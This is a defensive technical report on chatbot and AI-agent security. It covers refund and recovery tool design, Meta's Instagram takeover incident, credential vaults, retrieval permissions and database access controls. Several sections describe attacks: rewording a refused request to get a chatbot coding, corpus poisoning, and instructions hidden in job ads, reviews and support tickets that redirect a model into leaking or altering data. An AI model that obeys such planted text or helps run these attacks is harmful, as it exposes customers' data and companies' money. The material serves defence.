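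Under the test in *Moffatt*, he would probably have lost a claim for the car, because he had written the rules that produced the offer and could hardly say he reasonably relied on it. The harm to the dealer was ridicule. Vissers puts the parcel company DPD in the same group, because users got its chatbot to insult the company.

A plausible offer is more awkward. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, reports that a BMW dealer in Toronto withdrew its chatbot's offer for a customer's car as too generous, then honoured it. A dishonest visitor could talk a shop's chatbot into a believable promise, such as a 90-day return period, and keep a screenshot of only the last reply. The shop would need a log of the whole conversation to show how he got the promise.

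### Free use of the model and deliberate bills

The cybersecurity specialist Chema Alonso demonstrated another kind of misuse at a conference in Prague. Brejlová describes in *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* ("Your company chatbot may be working for hackers") how he asked the chatbot of a comics website for help with programming. It refused, but when he reworded the request, it wrote a program that draws a cat. He then showed how to connect the chatbot to other software, so that anyone could use it as a general-purpose model for recipes, stories or more code, at the expense of the company that runs it. This doesn't work on every chatbot, though Alonso says it does fairly often.

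An attacker can harm the company financially by sending the chatbot enough requests to run up a large bill, even if the answers are useless. Singh and colleagues class this as an economic form of denial of service.

Suppose each turn uses 8,000 input tokens (system prompt, help passages and conversation) and 1,000 output tokens, at assumed prices of $2 and $10 per million:

$$8{,}000 \times \frac{\$2}{1{,}000{,}000} + 1{,}000 \times \frac{\$10}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.016 + \$0.010 = \$0.026$$

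A thousand customers asking four questions each would cost the shop $104 a day. A single script sending one request every second would make 86,400 requests a day and cost about $2,250.

| Limits in force | Cost of a turn | Cost of a day at one request a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.026 | $2,246 |
| Answers of at most 300 tokens | $0.019 | $1,642 |
| The same, with at most 4,000 input tokens | $0.011 | $950 |
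| The same, with a budget of $150 a day | $0.011 | $150, used up after 3.8 hours |

Telling the model to refuse unrelated requests saves only part of the cost of answering them, because the shop still pays for the input. A 30-token refusal costs $0.0163, or 63 percent of the cost of a full answer. Refusals discourage freeloaders, who want the answer, but not saboteurs.

Limiting session length reduces cost because the program normally resends the whole conversation with every turn. If the first turn has 8,000 input tokens and each exchange adds 1,200, the hundredth turn costs about $0.26, ten times as much as the first, and the whole conversation costs about $14.50. Stopping at 20 turns keeps the total under a dollar. A script can avoid the limit by opening new sessions, and would need 4,320 a day to keep up one request a second. So the shop also has to count requests per account or network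 address, which an attacker with many addresses can partly get around.

Only the budget firmly limits the bill, but an attacker who uses it up shuts off the chatbot for everyone. The shop can reduce the disruption by falling back to an ordinary search of its help pages, which needs no model.

### Design choices for a chatbot that only talks

The shop should write its own answers on anything that could bind it, such as prices, return periods and refund conditions. The model then only picks an entry from a fixed list, and ordinary code displays the text that staff approved. A visitor who manipulates the model can make it pick the wrong entry, but can't make it write a new promise. The model can also pick wrongly by mistake and show a customer a rule that doesn't apply to them. It can still write freely where an error would do little harm, such as explaining how to measure a shelf.

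Limiting the chatbot to a narrow topic helps reduce both false answers and free use for unrelated tasks, provided that code enforces part of the limit. If the search finds no help page close to the question, the program can decline without calling the model. Users can get around this check by putting an unrelated request inside a question about parcels, as the comics chatbot showed, so the caps on length and spending are still needed.

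The simplest way to handle cancellations, complaints and questions outside the list is to hand them over to staff. California law will soon require something similar. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from 1 January businesses must try to connect a customer stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call back.

Developers should keep keys, passwords and customer records out of the chatbot's context. This is easy when the chatbot only talks, because it doesn't need them.

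## Business APIs: letting a chatbot act on a customer's account

If the shop reconnects its chatbot to the order database and the refund API, the chatbot can issue a mistaken refund before anyone reads the log, whereas the shop would have time to dispute a refund that was only promised. An order lookup that doesn't check who is asking can reveal a customer's address to a stranger. Letting the chatbot reset passwords would be riskier still, because whoever chooses the new password can do everything the account's owner could.

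The model only proposes actions on a customer's account. Program code has to check whether the user is allowed to take them, and it can't rely on what the user types, because a thief can type the same words as the customer.

### The Instagram account takeovers

Meta (2026) launched an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram in March. The company advertised that the assistant could carry out requests, such as resetting a password, and had begun offering it to some people who couldn't log in.

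On 31 May, Meta discovered that attackers were taking over Instagram accounts through an AI-assisted recovery tool called High Touch Support. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska, explains the failure. A user who is locked out can ask the tool to email a link for resetting the password. The system didn't check that the address the user gave was the one on the account, so attackers could have the link sent to their own address and choose a new password.

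The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give Meta's reported total as 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine, with the breach starting on 17 April. The first report on the filing, this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), gives the figure as "at least" 20,225, but the true number of takeovers may be lower. Meta counted users who had no two-factor authentication, whose password someone had reset through the tool, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Some of them may have used the tool themselves to get back in, so Hannah called Nebraska's 37 cases an upper bound, and SecurityWeek reports that the same caution applies to the total. The figure also depends on Meta judging correctly which accounts outsiders had entered, and it leaves out people whose password an attacker reset without entering the account.

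Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the owner's phone. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, attackers could request a reset on accounts with this protection but couldn't take them over. The login page still required the second proof, and the recovery tool had no way to skip it. The hackers said their method failed on such accounts, and Krebs on Security (2026) concludes that even a code by text message, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack.

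Meta switched the tool off on the day it discovered the attacks, removed the faulty code and cancelled the outstanding links. It locked the affected accounts until their owners proved their identity, and told them to choose new passwords. Hannah also promised a review of similar recovery systems across Meta's platforms. In its *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users on 12 June, Meta said it had fixed the bug and warned that the attackers might also have reached Facebook or Threads accounts connected to an Instagram account.

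### Prompt injection or a missing check

Hannah wrote that "The tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended", and blamed a bug in "a separate code path". Security experts who spoke to Reuters before the details were public instead described attackers persuading a chatbot, and classed this as prompt injection (Reuters, published in Khaleej Times as *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, 2026). Willison (2026) had already objected on 1 June that the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection, because the hackers had simply asked for access and the bot was able to give it.

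The published evidence favours a missing authorisation check over direct prompt injection as the explanation. Showing that it was prompt injection would require evidence that Meta had told the model to refuse unfamiliar addresses, and nobody has published the model's instructions. The video that Krebs on Security describes shows a plain request to connect a new email address. Each takeover also required Meta's servers to send a code or link to an address that didn't belong to the account. Checking that address against the one on file would have prevented this, whatever text the model had read.

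Meta's claim that the tool worked properly is still too generous, because a recovery tool that sends reset links to strangers fails the account's owner. The claim is plausible only if "the tool" means the conversational part, and outsiders can't check even that. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters, "The model was given privileged actions without privileged access controls." His description fits Meta's technical explanation better than it fits the label of prompt injection.

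The diagnosis determines what a company repairs. If Meta had treated this as prompt injection, it might have bought a filter for hostile messages. That filter could not have blocked the attackers without also blocking people who really had lost both their password and their old mailbox, because both groups would make much the same request.

### The refund tool with a customer number from the model

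Suppose the shop's refund tool takes a customer number, an order number and an amount, all filled in by the model. The program holds a key that lets it refund any order. The only limits are in the system prompt, which tells the model to deal only with the customer's own orders and to refund only the delivery charge on late parcels.

A customer has bought a lamp for €180 and paid €6 for delivery, and the lamp arrived on time. If he gets the model to ignore the system prompt, it can refund the full €186 while he keeps the lamp. The model can also use another customer's number to look up her orders and print them in the chat.

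An attacker who gets the chatbot to refund another customer's order probably won't receive the money, because payment systems usually refund the card that paid. The shop would still lose it. If the shop also offers refunds as voucher codes and the chatbot displays them, the attacker could spend the customer's voucher. If the shop has 5,000 recent orders averaging €60, the model could issue €300,000 in refunds, restricted only by a few sentences in its prompt.

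Asking the visitor for a name and postcode doesn't verify his identity if the model judges the answer, because the model might accept a wrong one. A neighbour would also know the customer's name and postcode.

### The same tool with a customer number from the session

In the safer version, the tool can refund only delivery charges, and its only argument is an order number. When the customer logs in, the website gives his browser a session token, a long random value that identifies him on each later request. The program attaches this token to every call without putting it in the context, much as Include Security recommends for Eve's credential. The refund service uses the token to identify the customer.

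For an order $o$, the refund service pays

$$P(o)=\begin{cases}d_o & \text{if } \mathrm{owner}(o)=c,\; L_o>7,\; r_o=0 \text{ and } n_c<2\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the customer identified by the session, $d_o$ is the delivery charge in the order record, and $L_o$ is the number of days the parcel is late according to the carrier. The amount already refunded for delivery is $r_o$, and $n_c$ counts this customer's automatic refunds in the past 90 days. The model can affect these values only by choosing $o$. If it chooses someone else's order, the first condition fails and the service pays nothing.

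| What the visitor wants | Customer number from the model | Customer number from the session |
|---|---|---|
| See another customer's order | The model can fetch and print it | The order service refuses |
| Get back the price of his lamp | The model can refund €186 | The tool can't refund goods |
| Get €6 for a parcel that was on time | The model can refund it | The refund service refuses |
| Get the same refund twice | Possible until the payment system objects | The refund service refuses |
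| Get a third refund in 90 days | Possible | The request goes to staff |
| Get a false message that a refund is on its way | Possible | Possible |

With these checks, a customer can get at most €12 in 90 days through the chatbot, and only for parcels that were late. If 2 percent of the 5,000 orders qualify, the total at risk falls from €300,000 to about €600 (100 orders at €6 each), which the shop owes under its own rules anyway. The limit of two refunds catches patterns the other checks miss, such as a customer repeatedly getting the carrier to record late deliveries.

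The order lookup needs the same ownership check, either in its own code or in the database through row-level security. The refund service also has to check $r_o$ and record the payment as a single operation. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests can both pass the check before either refund is recorded. This can happen without an attacker, for example when the program retries after a slow response.

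The model can still pick the wrong one of the customer's own orders, or request a refund when she only asked how refunds work. It can also tell her that the money is on its way when the service rejected the request. The program can prevent most of the confusion by displaying the service's answer in fixed wording beside the model's reply. None of this protects a customer who has left herself logged in on a shared computer, since anyone using it has her session.

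Narrow tools take more work than a general one. The shop needs a separate tool for each kind of refund, and the chatbot can't help a customer with an unusual case. In return, developers can state the largest possible loss for each tool, which they can't do for a tool that accepts any amount for any reason. The action-selector pattern takes the idea further by having the model choose only from a fixed list of actions.

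### Extra authentication

A session shows that somebody logged in, perhaps several days ago. That is enough for checking where a parcel is, but the program should ask for fresh proof of identity before it changes a delivery address or a password.

The program should send a verification code to an address or phone number that the shop had before the conversation began. A code sent to an address the visitor has just supplied, as happened at Instagram, proves only that the visitor can read messages sent there. The customer should then type the code into an ordinary form beside the chat, where the program checks it and the model never receives it. Each code should be valid for one specific action, so that a customer who thinks she is confirming a change of delivery time can't approve a change of email address.

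| Action | Proof of identity | Further limit |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours, returns policy | None | None |
| Where is my parcel? | Logged-in session | The customer's own orders |
| Refund of a delivery charge | Logged-in session | The four conditions above |
| New delivery address for an order | Session and a fresh code | Only before dispatch |
| New email address | Session and a code to the old address | A waiting period, with a warning to the old address |
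| Password reset | Access to the address on record | The link goes nowhere else |

The last row differs because people who have forgotten their password have no session. Meta offers its assistant to both logged-in and logged-out users, but code can take the identity from a login only for those who are logged in. For the others, it has to rely on contact details the owner confirmed earlier. The Decoder suggests a confirmation sent to the original address or a notification on a device the owner has already verified, and adds that the interface available to Meta's AI lacked such a check.

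The chatbot also must not control the second proof of identity. Meta's product page lists setting up two-factor authentication and changing contact details among the assistant's tasks. These services are useful to a logged-in customer, but if a recovery tool could replace both the phone number and the password in one conversation, two-factor authentication would no longer stop an attacker who controlled that conversation.

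### Requests that go to staff

Some locked-out customers have also lost access to their old mailbox. They need a link sent to a new address, which is also what a thief wants, so a check against the stored address can't help them. The shop can have staff handle these cases and ask for other evidence, such as details of past payments or an identity document. It can also refuse and tell the customer to open a new account. That is reasonable for a shop, but not for a service like Instagram, where a customer could lose ten years of photographs.

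Staff also make mistakes. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecommunications company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are vulnerable to the same persuasion attackers have long used on support employees. Passing a request to an employee therefore adds little protection if she can take the same unrestricted action and sees only the chat. She should see the order, the carrier's record and earlier refunds directly from the shop's systems, because the visitor may have influenced the model's summary.

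The drawback is that this takes longer. A blog quoted by Krebs on Security says that recovering a valuable Instagram account could take weeks, and Meta built its assistant partly to reduce such delays. The shop has far fewer cases and can send the unusual ones to staff while the chatbot handles late parcels.

### Keeping credentials out of the context

The program needs a key to call the refund API, but the model doesn't. If a developer puts the key in a tool description, the model can repeat it. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* that the program may also copy the model's context, including the key, into chat histories, logs, error reports and the assistant's memory. Even if the model never reveals the key, a thief who reads one of these copies can use the key from their own computer.

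Developers can avoid this by keeping keys in a vault, a separate service that adds them to requests. The model or its code specifies a connection, such as "GitHub", and the vault attaches the key once the code can no longer access the request. The vault attaches the key only to requests going to that connection's web address.

Kenney and colleagues tested such a vault, their employer's Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. They ran 16 checks from inside the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent's code runs, and wrote down the expected result of each before starting. One experiment used a connection to GitHub, and the other used one to FRED, a source of economic data.

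They looked for keys in the sandbox's 20 environment variables (settings that programs can read) and in 12 places where software often stores credentials. They also sent requests to three sites that return whatever they receive, which would have exposed a key attached to the wrong request. They found none. A request to OpenAI failed for lack of a key, so the vault hadn't sent the GitHub key there either. A request to GitHub succeeded, which showed that the lack of leaks wasn't due to the sandbox having no internet connection.

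All 16 checks gave the expected result, but the FRED connection didn't work. The vault put the key in a request header, while FRED requires it in the web address, so FRED rejected the call. This failure doesn't lower the score of 16 out of 16 because the researchers scored security separately from whether a connection worked. It also shows that a badly configured vault can fail without exposing the key.

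The team searched one product on one day and found no keys in the places it looked. It did not attack a model or test what happens when a website redirects a request to another address. The team also scored the priority of eight threats from 1 to 25, before and after adding the vault. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many rights fell only from 20 to 15. These are the researchers' own estimates, but the difference makes sense because a deceived model can request a refund without seeing the refund key, which the vault attaches to the request.

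Kenney and colleagues therefore recommend separate credentials for reading and writing, checks outside the model on each action, and human approval for transfers and deletions. At the shop, the order lookup would use a key that can't issue refunds, so a mistake in the lookup tool couldn't move money.

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

A vault also puts many keys in one place. Drift, an AI website chatbot owned by the sales-software firm Salesloft, shows what can happen when someone steals them. According to The Record, companies usually connect Drift to Salesforce, where they store their customer data. For each connection, Drift held an OAuth token that gave it access to the company's data.

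Between March and June 2025, attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded code from it. They then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens, according to findings by the security firm Mandiant, which Salesloft published. From 8 August to at least 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers. Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The attackers were especially interested in keys to other systems, such as Amazon's cloud and the data service Snowflake, according to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025). If a company had stored a password in a support record, the attackers could therefore break into another of its systems too.

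Salesloft's first alert, on 20 August, asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which cancels the old tokens. The alert didn't mention any theft, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Google published its warning six days later. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that Google then found the attackers had also targeted tokens for Drift's other connections, including email, and advised customers to treat all the tokens as stolen.

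The attackers never needed to deceive the chatbot or even talk to it, so the most careful system prompt would have made no difference. Google found no vulnerability in Salesforce, because the tokens were genuine. SecurityWeek (2025) reports that Salesloft told customers the cause was the GitHub break-in, not a weakness in Drift. That doesn't explain why a break-in at GitHub could lead to customers' tokens. In September 2025, CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft hadn't explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account.

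A company that connects such a chatbot can limit the damage by granting it fewer rights. A sales chatbot may need to add contacts, but it rarely needs to read ten years of support records. The company can also set an alarm for unusually large exports and, where the other system allows it, accept the token only from the chatbot provider's servers.

The shop can likewise put its refund checks in the chatbot's program or in the refund service. If they are in the program and the refund API accepts any request with the program's key, a thief who has that key can skip them all. If the refund service makes the checks itself and requires a customer's session token, the thief can't get a refund with the key alone.

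## Databases: document retrieval and generated queries

The shop's order lookup runs a query that a developer wrote in advance, with a placeholder for the order number. It can't answer questions the developer didn't expect, such as how much a customer has spent on lamps since last winter. For open questions about documents, an application can use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For questions about tables, the model can write a database query, which the program then runs. With either method, the developer has to limit which data can be reached. Include Security advises assuming that a user can access anything the model can read.

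### How document retrieval works

Suppose a company wants its office copilot to answer questions from 200,000 shared documents. The documents don't all fit into the model's context, so a program prepares an index in advance. It splits each document into chunks of a few hundred words. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The index stores each vector with the chunk's text and a pointer to the original document.

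When an employee asks a question, the program turns it into a vector too and looks for the closest chunks. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the vector of the question and $d$ is the vector of a chunk. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the question and the chunk have little in common. The program adds the highest-scoring chunks, perhaps ten, to the context.

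None of these steps involves permissions unless the developer adds them. The file server records who may open the minutes of a board meeting, but a chunk of those minutes is a copy, with only the permissions that the indexing program attached to it. Splitting can also separate a passage from the heading that marked the whole document as confidential. The vectors need protection too, because they may not be anonymous. Singh and colleagues describe an attack in which someone intercepts the vectors of search queries and reconstructs personal data from them.

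### Where to enforce permissions

A software firm with 50 client companies can give each client a separate index and choose the index from the user's login. A search then can't return another client's text, because the index doesn't contain it. This protection fails if the program opens the wrong index, for example by taking the client's number from the model instead of the session. Separate indexes are also impractical inside a company where each of 2,000 employees can read a different set of files.

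Such a company can filter before the search. Each chunk carries a list of the groups that may read the document, and the search considers only chunks whose list includes one of the employee's groups. But these lists are copies and go out of date. If the personnel department withdraws someone's access to a file at nine in the morning and the index updates its lists only at night, the copilot can quote the file to that person for the rest of the day. The program also has to treat a chunk with a missing list as closed to everyone, since otherwise the whole company could read it.

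Filtering after the search avoids the stale lists. The program searches the whole index, then checks with the file server whether the employee may open each document it found. But the filter may remove nearly every result. If an employee can read 5 percent of the chunks and access is unrelated to topic, an average of one of the 20 closest chunks that the search returns will pass the filter. The chance that none pass is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent. The real figure should be better, because people mostly ask about their own work and have access to the files for it, but the program may still need to fetch several batches to get enough results.

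Late filtering can also leak information if the program uses the results before checking them. It might send all 20 to another service to sort them by relevance, or reveal a good deal by telling the employee that it found 14 documents about redundancies that he is not allowed to open.

A company can combine the two filters, using the stored lists to narrow the search and the file server to check the final ten chunks. This adds ten permission checks per question but catches access revoked since the nightly update. With any arrangement, code has to remove forbidden text before the model receives it, because telling the model to ignore that text still leaves it in the context. A program also bypasses every filter if it stores an answer given to a manager to save money and reuses it when a trainee asks the same question.

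### Files shared too widely before the copilot arrived

Even a perfect filter enforces wrong permissions, such as those on the salary list that the curious employee's copilot found. These mistakes build up over years. For example, someone shares a folder with the whole company because it is quicker than listing six names, or a project group with access to a client's contracts grows from five people to eighty.

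Document retrieval makes these files easy to find. An employee who asks whether his office will close can find the closure plan without knowing the file's name or any of its wording, because the search matches meaning. The model then puts the relevant sentence into its answer, so he doesn't have to open the file.

Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the lack of guardrails at Copilot's launch staggering and says AI could roam freely across SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents. IDM's *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview* cites a Gartner survey of IT leaders in which 40 percent of organisations had delayed Copilot by three months or more because of oversharing. The survey didn't measure how often employees received something they shouldn't have.

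The company can start by finding files that everyone can open and correcting the permissions on those that contain salaries, health records or passwords. Meanwhile, it can exclude whole document collections from the copilot's search. Deleting old files also helps and is probably the cheapest measure.

Many companies also rely on sensitivity labels, marks such as "confidential" that a person or a program attaches to a file. According to Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, whether Copilot can read a labeled file depends on the usage rights that the label grants and on whether the company has a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that applies to Copilot, not on the label's name. Even with such a rule, Bertram writes, information can still leak through citations, titles, and files that users upload to the chat.

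A rule based on labels also misses files that nobody has labelled, as IDM points out. Microsoft plans to close part of this gap. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports a control that would keep such files out of answers from Copilot Cowork if Microsoft's software has already classified them as sensitive. The estimated release is January 2027. The control will miss whatever the classifier misses, so it doesn't replace correcting the permissions. (A separate preview setting keeps outside email out of Copilot's source material, though Asböck (2026), in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, notes that it is off by default.)

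### The confidential emails of early 2026

A correct rule can also fail because of a bug. In early 2026, several news outlets reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot had summarised emails labelled confidential, although companies had set rules to exclude them. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* explains that a code error made Copilot Chat pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft told ITPro that it had since corrected the configuration for customers worldwide.

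It isn't clear how long the problem lasted. Fox News reports that it began on 21 January, but ITPro and TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* report that it was first noticed that day, in which case it may have begun earlier.

Microsoft says that Copilot returned emails users had written themselves, and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. If so, no employee read a colleague's mail because of the bug, despite the word "snoop" in ITPro's headline. TechRadar adds that inboxes were unaffected, though messages in the two affected folders presumably quoted some incoming mail.

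The access permissions still worked, but the label rule failed. That is less serious than the headline implies, but companies have good reasons for such rules. A company may have promised a client that no AI system will process the client's documents. An employee may paste a summary of a confidential email into a new, unlabeled file. The rule also limits the damage from indirect prompt injection, because an attacker who redirects a copilot can't make it forward a message it never receives. While the bug lasted, two folders lacked that protection, although ITPro reports no attack that exploited it.

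### Corpus poisoning

Permissions control who can read from an index. Somebody also has to control who can write to it. In corpus poisoning, an attacker plants text in a document collection so that a model will later give false answers based on it. The planted text has to be among the passages that the search returns, and it then has to change the answer:

$$P(\text{false answer})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{changes the answer}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

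Suppose a fraudster gets a document into a company's shared files that falsely gives a new bank account for a supplier. If the search returns this document for 60 percent of the ways employees ask about the supplier's account, and the document changes the answer in half of those cases, the attack works 30 percent of the time. The document needs only a false statement and no instructions to the model, so a filter that looks for hidden commands would miss it. It is also likely to be retrieved, because a page about a supplier's bank account resembles a question about that account.

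Zou, Geng and colleagues described these two conditions in *PoisonedRAG* (2024), one of the first studies of the attack. They planted five texts for each target question in collections of millions and got the false answer they wanted about 90 percent of the time. The size of the collection gave little protection because only the top few results reach the model. If the search returns five passages, all five can be planted ones. The researchers picked the questions in advance, so the figure applies to an attacker who wants a particular false answer. The models they used are also old now.

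The same thing can happen when a chatbot reads records from a database. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) built a job site where employers could post advertisements and job seekers could ask a chatbot about them. They planted an advertisement that made the chatbot tell other users there were no jobs. This worked in all 30 attempts when the program ran a single query per question, and in 60 percent of attempts when the model could run several. In the failures, the chatbot either left the planted advertisement out or listed it with the others. A user who asks for all the advertisements gets the planted one too, so retrieval was certain in this test.

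A company can make an attacker's text harder to retrieve by restricting who adds documents to the index and limiting how many passages a single author contributes to an answer. The limit would stop one account from supplying all five retrieved passages, but not an attacker with five accounts. The company can also make retrieved text less able to change the answer by having the program take certain facts from one approved source only. For example, the copilot should look up supplier bank accounts in the accounting system, even if a shared document mentions one. Showing the source and date beside an answer also helps, if the employee looks at them. Detectors that scan retrieved passages can lower the risk further.

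Only staff write the shop's help pages, so an outsider would have to break into an employee's account to plant text in them. If the shop adds product reviews to the same index, anyone who can post a review can plant text. Keeping reviews in a separate index would let the program use them for questions about a lamp's quality and ignore them for questions about refunds.

### Queries written by the model

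If the model writes the SQL, the application loses the protection of parameterised queries, because the visitor's words influence the whole command. The database still receives a well-formed query. In prompt-to-SQL injection, an attacker uses ordinary language to make the model write a query that the attacker isn't entitled to run. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) treats this as one of several familiar web attacks that now pass through a model. It argues that the vulnerability usually lies in the component that trusts the model's output, not in the model.

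Pedro and colleagues gave the first detailed account of the attack. Their job site used the LangChain toolkit and GPT-3.5, and the chatbot's database account could read and change every table. With the toolkit's standard instructions, the chatbot deleted a table or listed all the users when asked. The researchers then added rules to the prompt, including an instruction to return only data about the logged-in user. This instruction stopped a plain request for somebody else's email address but failed when the attacker lied about who he was.

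They also hid instructions in a job advertisement that made the chatbot replace another user's email address while answering an innocent question. This attack needs several queries, so it worked only where the model could run more than one. Five of the seven models they tried were reliable enough for that kind of chatbot. Of those five, GPT-4 resisted best and was the only one on which they couldn't reproduce the change of address, though the simpler attacks worked on it. These models are more than three years old, so the attacks' success rates don't tell us much about current models. Their observation that only the prompt prevented a visitor from accessing the whole database is still relevant.

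Newer tests measure how well models follow access rules when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei and Yang (2026) added job roles to three existing collections of database questions. The model received the question, the database's structure and a list of the columns the role could use, and had to write a permitted query or refuse. GPT-5 broke the rules on 2.6 percent of the questions in the easiest collection, 10.5 percent in the second and 17.8 percent in the hardest.

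These percentages are shares of all questions, including those the role was allowed to ask, so the rate among forbidden questions is probably higher. But they also count cases in which the model should have refused and instead wrote a query using only permitted columns. Such a query may be useless, but it exposes nothing forbidden. For the smaller GPT-5 mini on the second collection, only about a third of the violations (69 of 194 in an average run) referenced a real forbidden column.

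Hiding the forbidden columns from the model roughly halved the attempts to use them for several models. But for GPT-5 mini, attempts rose from 69 to 144 per run because the model guessed the names of columns it had not been shown. Such a guess succeeds if the database account has access to the column.

Another approach is to have a second model check each query. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues tested this on two collections in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025). When GPT-4o mini wrote the query and judged the permissions in one step, it failed to refuse 29 percent of the forbidden requests in the first collection and 24 percent in the second. A separate check reduced these figures to 14 and 5 percent, which is still far too many for salaries or medical records. To determine the correct answer for each case, the researchers used ordinary code that compared the query's tables and columns with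 the role's permissions. A database makes the same comparison whenever it runs a query, without a model. Fei and Yang likewise say that enforcement should stay in the database, and present their test as a measure of how useful the model is when the database refuses forbidden queries.

### One query under four arrangements

Suppose the shop's order table contains 5,000 recent orders, with each customer's name and address, the items, the total and an internal fraud score. The same database has a table of staff accounts. Customer 17, who is logged in and has placed three orders, gets the model to write a query for every column of every order.

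With full access, the database returns all 5,000 orders. They may not all fit into the context at once, but the user can ask for them in batches. He can also have the model read the staff accounts, change the delivery address on somebody's order or delete the table.

The shop could instead give the chatbot a read-only account that can open only the order table. The chatbot then cannot read the staff accounts or change an order, but the query for all the orders still succeeds because the account is allowed to read them. Pedro and colleagues found the same limit when they tested such an account on an online bookshop. It stopped the attacks that changed or deleted data, but not those that read it.

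Row-level security makes the database itself decide which rows each user can see. The developer writes the rule once, for instance that the customer number on the order must match the customer in the session, and the database applies it to every query. If $T$ is the order table, $\phi$ the condition in the model's query and $c$ the logged-in customer, the result is

$$\{\,r\in T : \phi(r)\ \text{and}\ \mathrm{owner}(r)=c\,\}$$

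However much an attacker influences $\phi$, the worst he can do is make it true for every row. He then gets all the orders of customer 17, which are his own. The result also includes his fraud score, because the rule filters rows but not columns. The shop has to withhold that column with a separate permission.

The guarantee depends on $c$. The program has to pass the user's identity to the database, and developers often store it as a customer number in a setting on the database connection. If queries can change that setting, a manipulated model can write a query that changes it and read another customer's orders. The identity should come from something queries can't alter, such as a separate database login. Programs also reuse connections to save time, so a program that doesn't reset the number may run the next customer's query under the previous customer's identity. Some accounts bypass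 the rules. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, these include administrators and, by default, the table's owner.

Pedro and colleagues applied a version of this idea outside the database, with a program that rewrote each query so that it could read only the current user's rows. The rewriting took about two milliseconds and stopped the attacks that read other people's data. This method works only if the program recognises every way a query can refer to a table, so row-level security is generally the better choice where the database offers it.

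In the last arrangement, the developer writes a query that fetches the order number, items, total and status for one customer and one month. The program identifies the customer from the session and the model supplies only the month, so the model cannot make the query return all the orders.

| Arrangement | Orders that customer 17 can read | What else leaks | What he can change |
|---|---|---|---|
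| Full access | All 5,000 | Staff accounts and every other table | Anything |
| Read-only account for the order table | All 5,000 | Everyone's fraud score | Nothing |
| The same, with row-level security | His own 3 | His own fraud score | Nothing |
| Fixed parameterised query | His own 3 | Nothing | Nothing |

Fixed queries work well for the shop because most customers ask the same few things about their orders, but they don't suit a sales analyst, whose job is to ask new questions. The company can instead let the model write SQL for her under a read-only account with row and column permissions, plus a time limit so that one huge query doesn't slow the database for everyone. Some leaks will remain. Fei and Yang give the example of a user who isn't allowed to see salaries but can calculate them from hourly wages and hours worked. Their benchmark doesn't cover this, and ordinary database permissions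 don't prevent it.

None of the four arrangements makes the returned text trustworthy. Pedro and colleagues planted instructions in a product review on the bookshop site, and the attack began when another customer asked the chatbot about reviews. Row-level security can't prevent this, because everyone is allowed to read reviews.

### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase hosts databases for app developers and publishes an MCP server that lets a coding assistant query them. In mid-2025, General Analysis showed how an outsider could use a support ticket to get data out of such a database. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarises the attack and notes that this one server supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

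According to Pomerium, a vendor of access-control software, the database had row-level security, and three parties had different access rights. A customer could create a ticket and add messages to it. A support agent could read and answer tickets but couldn't open the sensitive tables. The developer's assistant, in the code editor Cursor, connected through an account called service_role, which bypasses row-level security by design and can run any query on any table.

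The attacker wrote instructions into a ticket, but they had no effect until the developer asked her assistant to show the latest tickets. The model then read the instructions, fetched private data from another table and wrote it into the ticket, where the attacker could read it. The database allowed every step because the account had permission, which made the assistant a clear case of a confused deputy.

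Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) concedes the main point, that connecting an assistant to a live database without further safeguards can leak data. But it counters that no customer had reported such a leak and that the MCP server doesn't bypass row-level security, which stays fully enforced. The database does enforce those rules, but the account in the demonstration was exempt from them. Supabase acknowledges that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did in this case.

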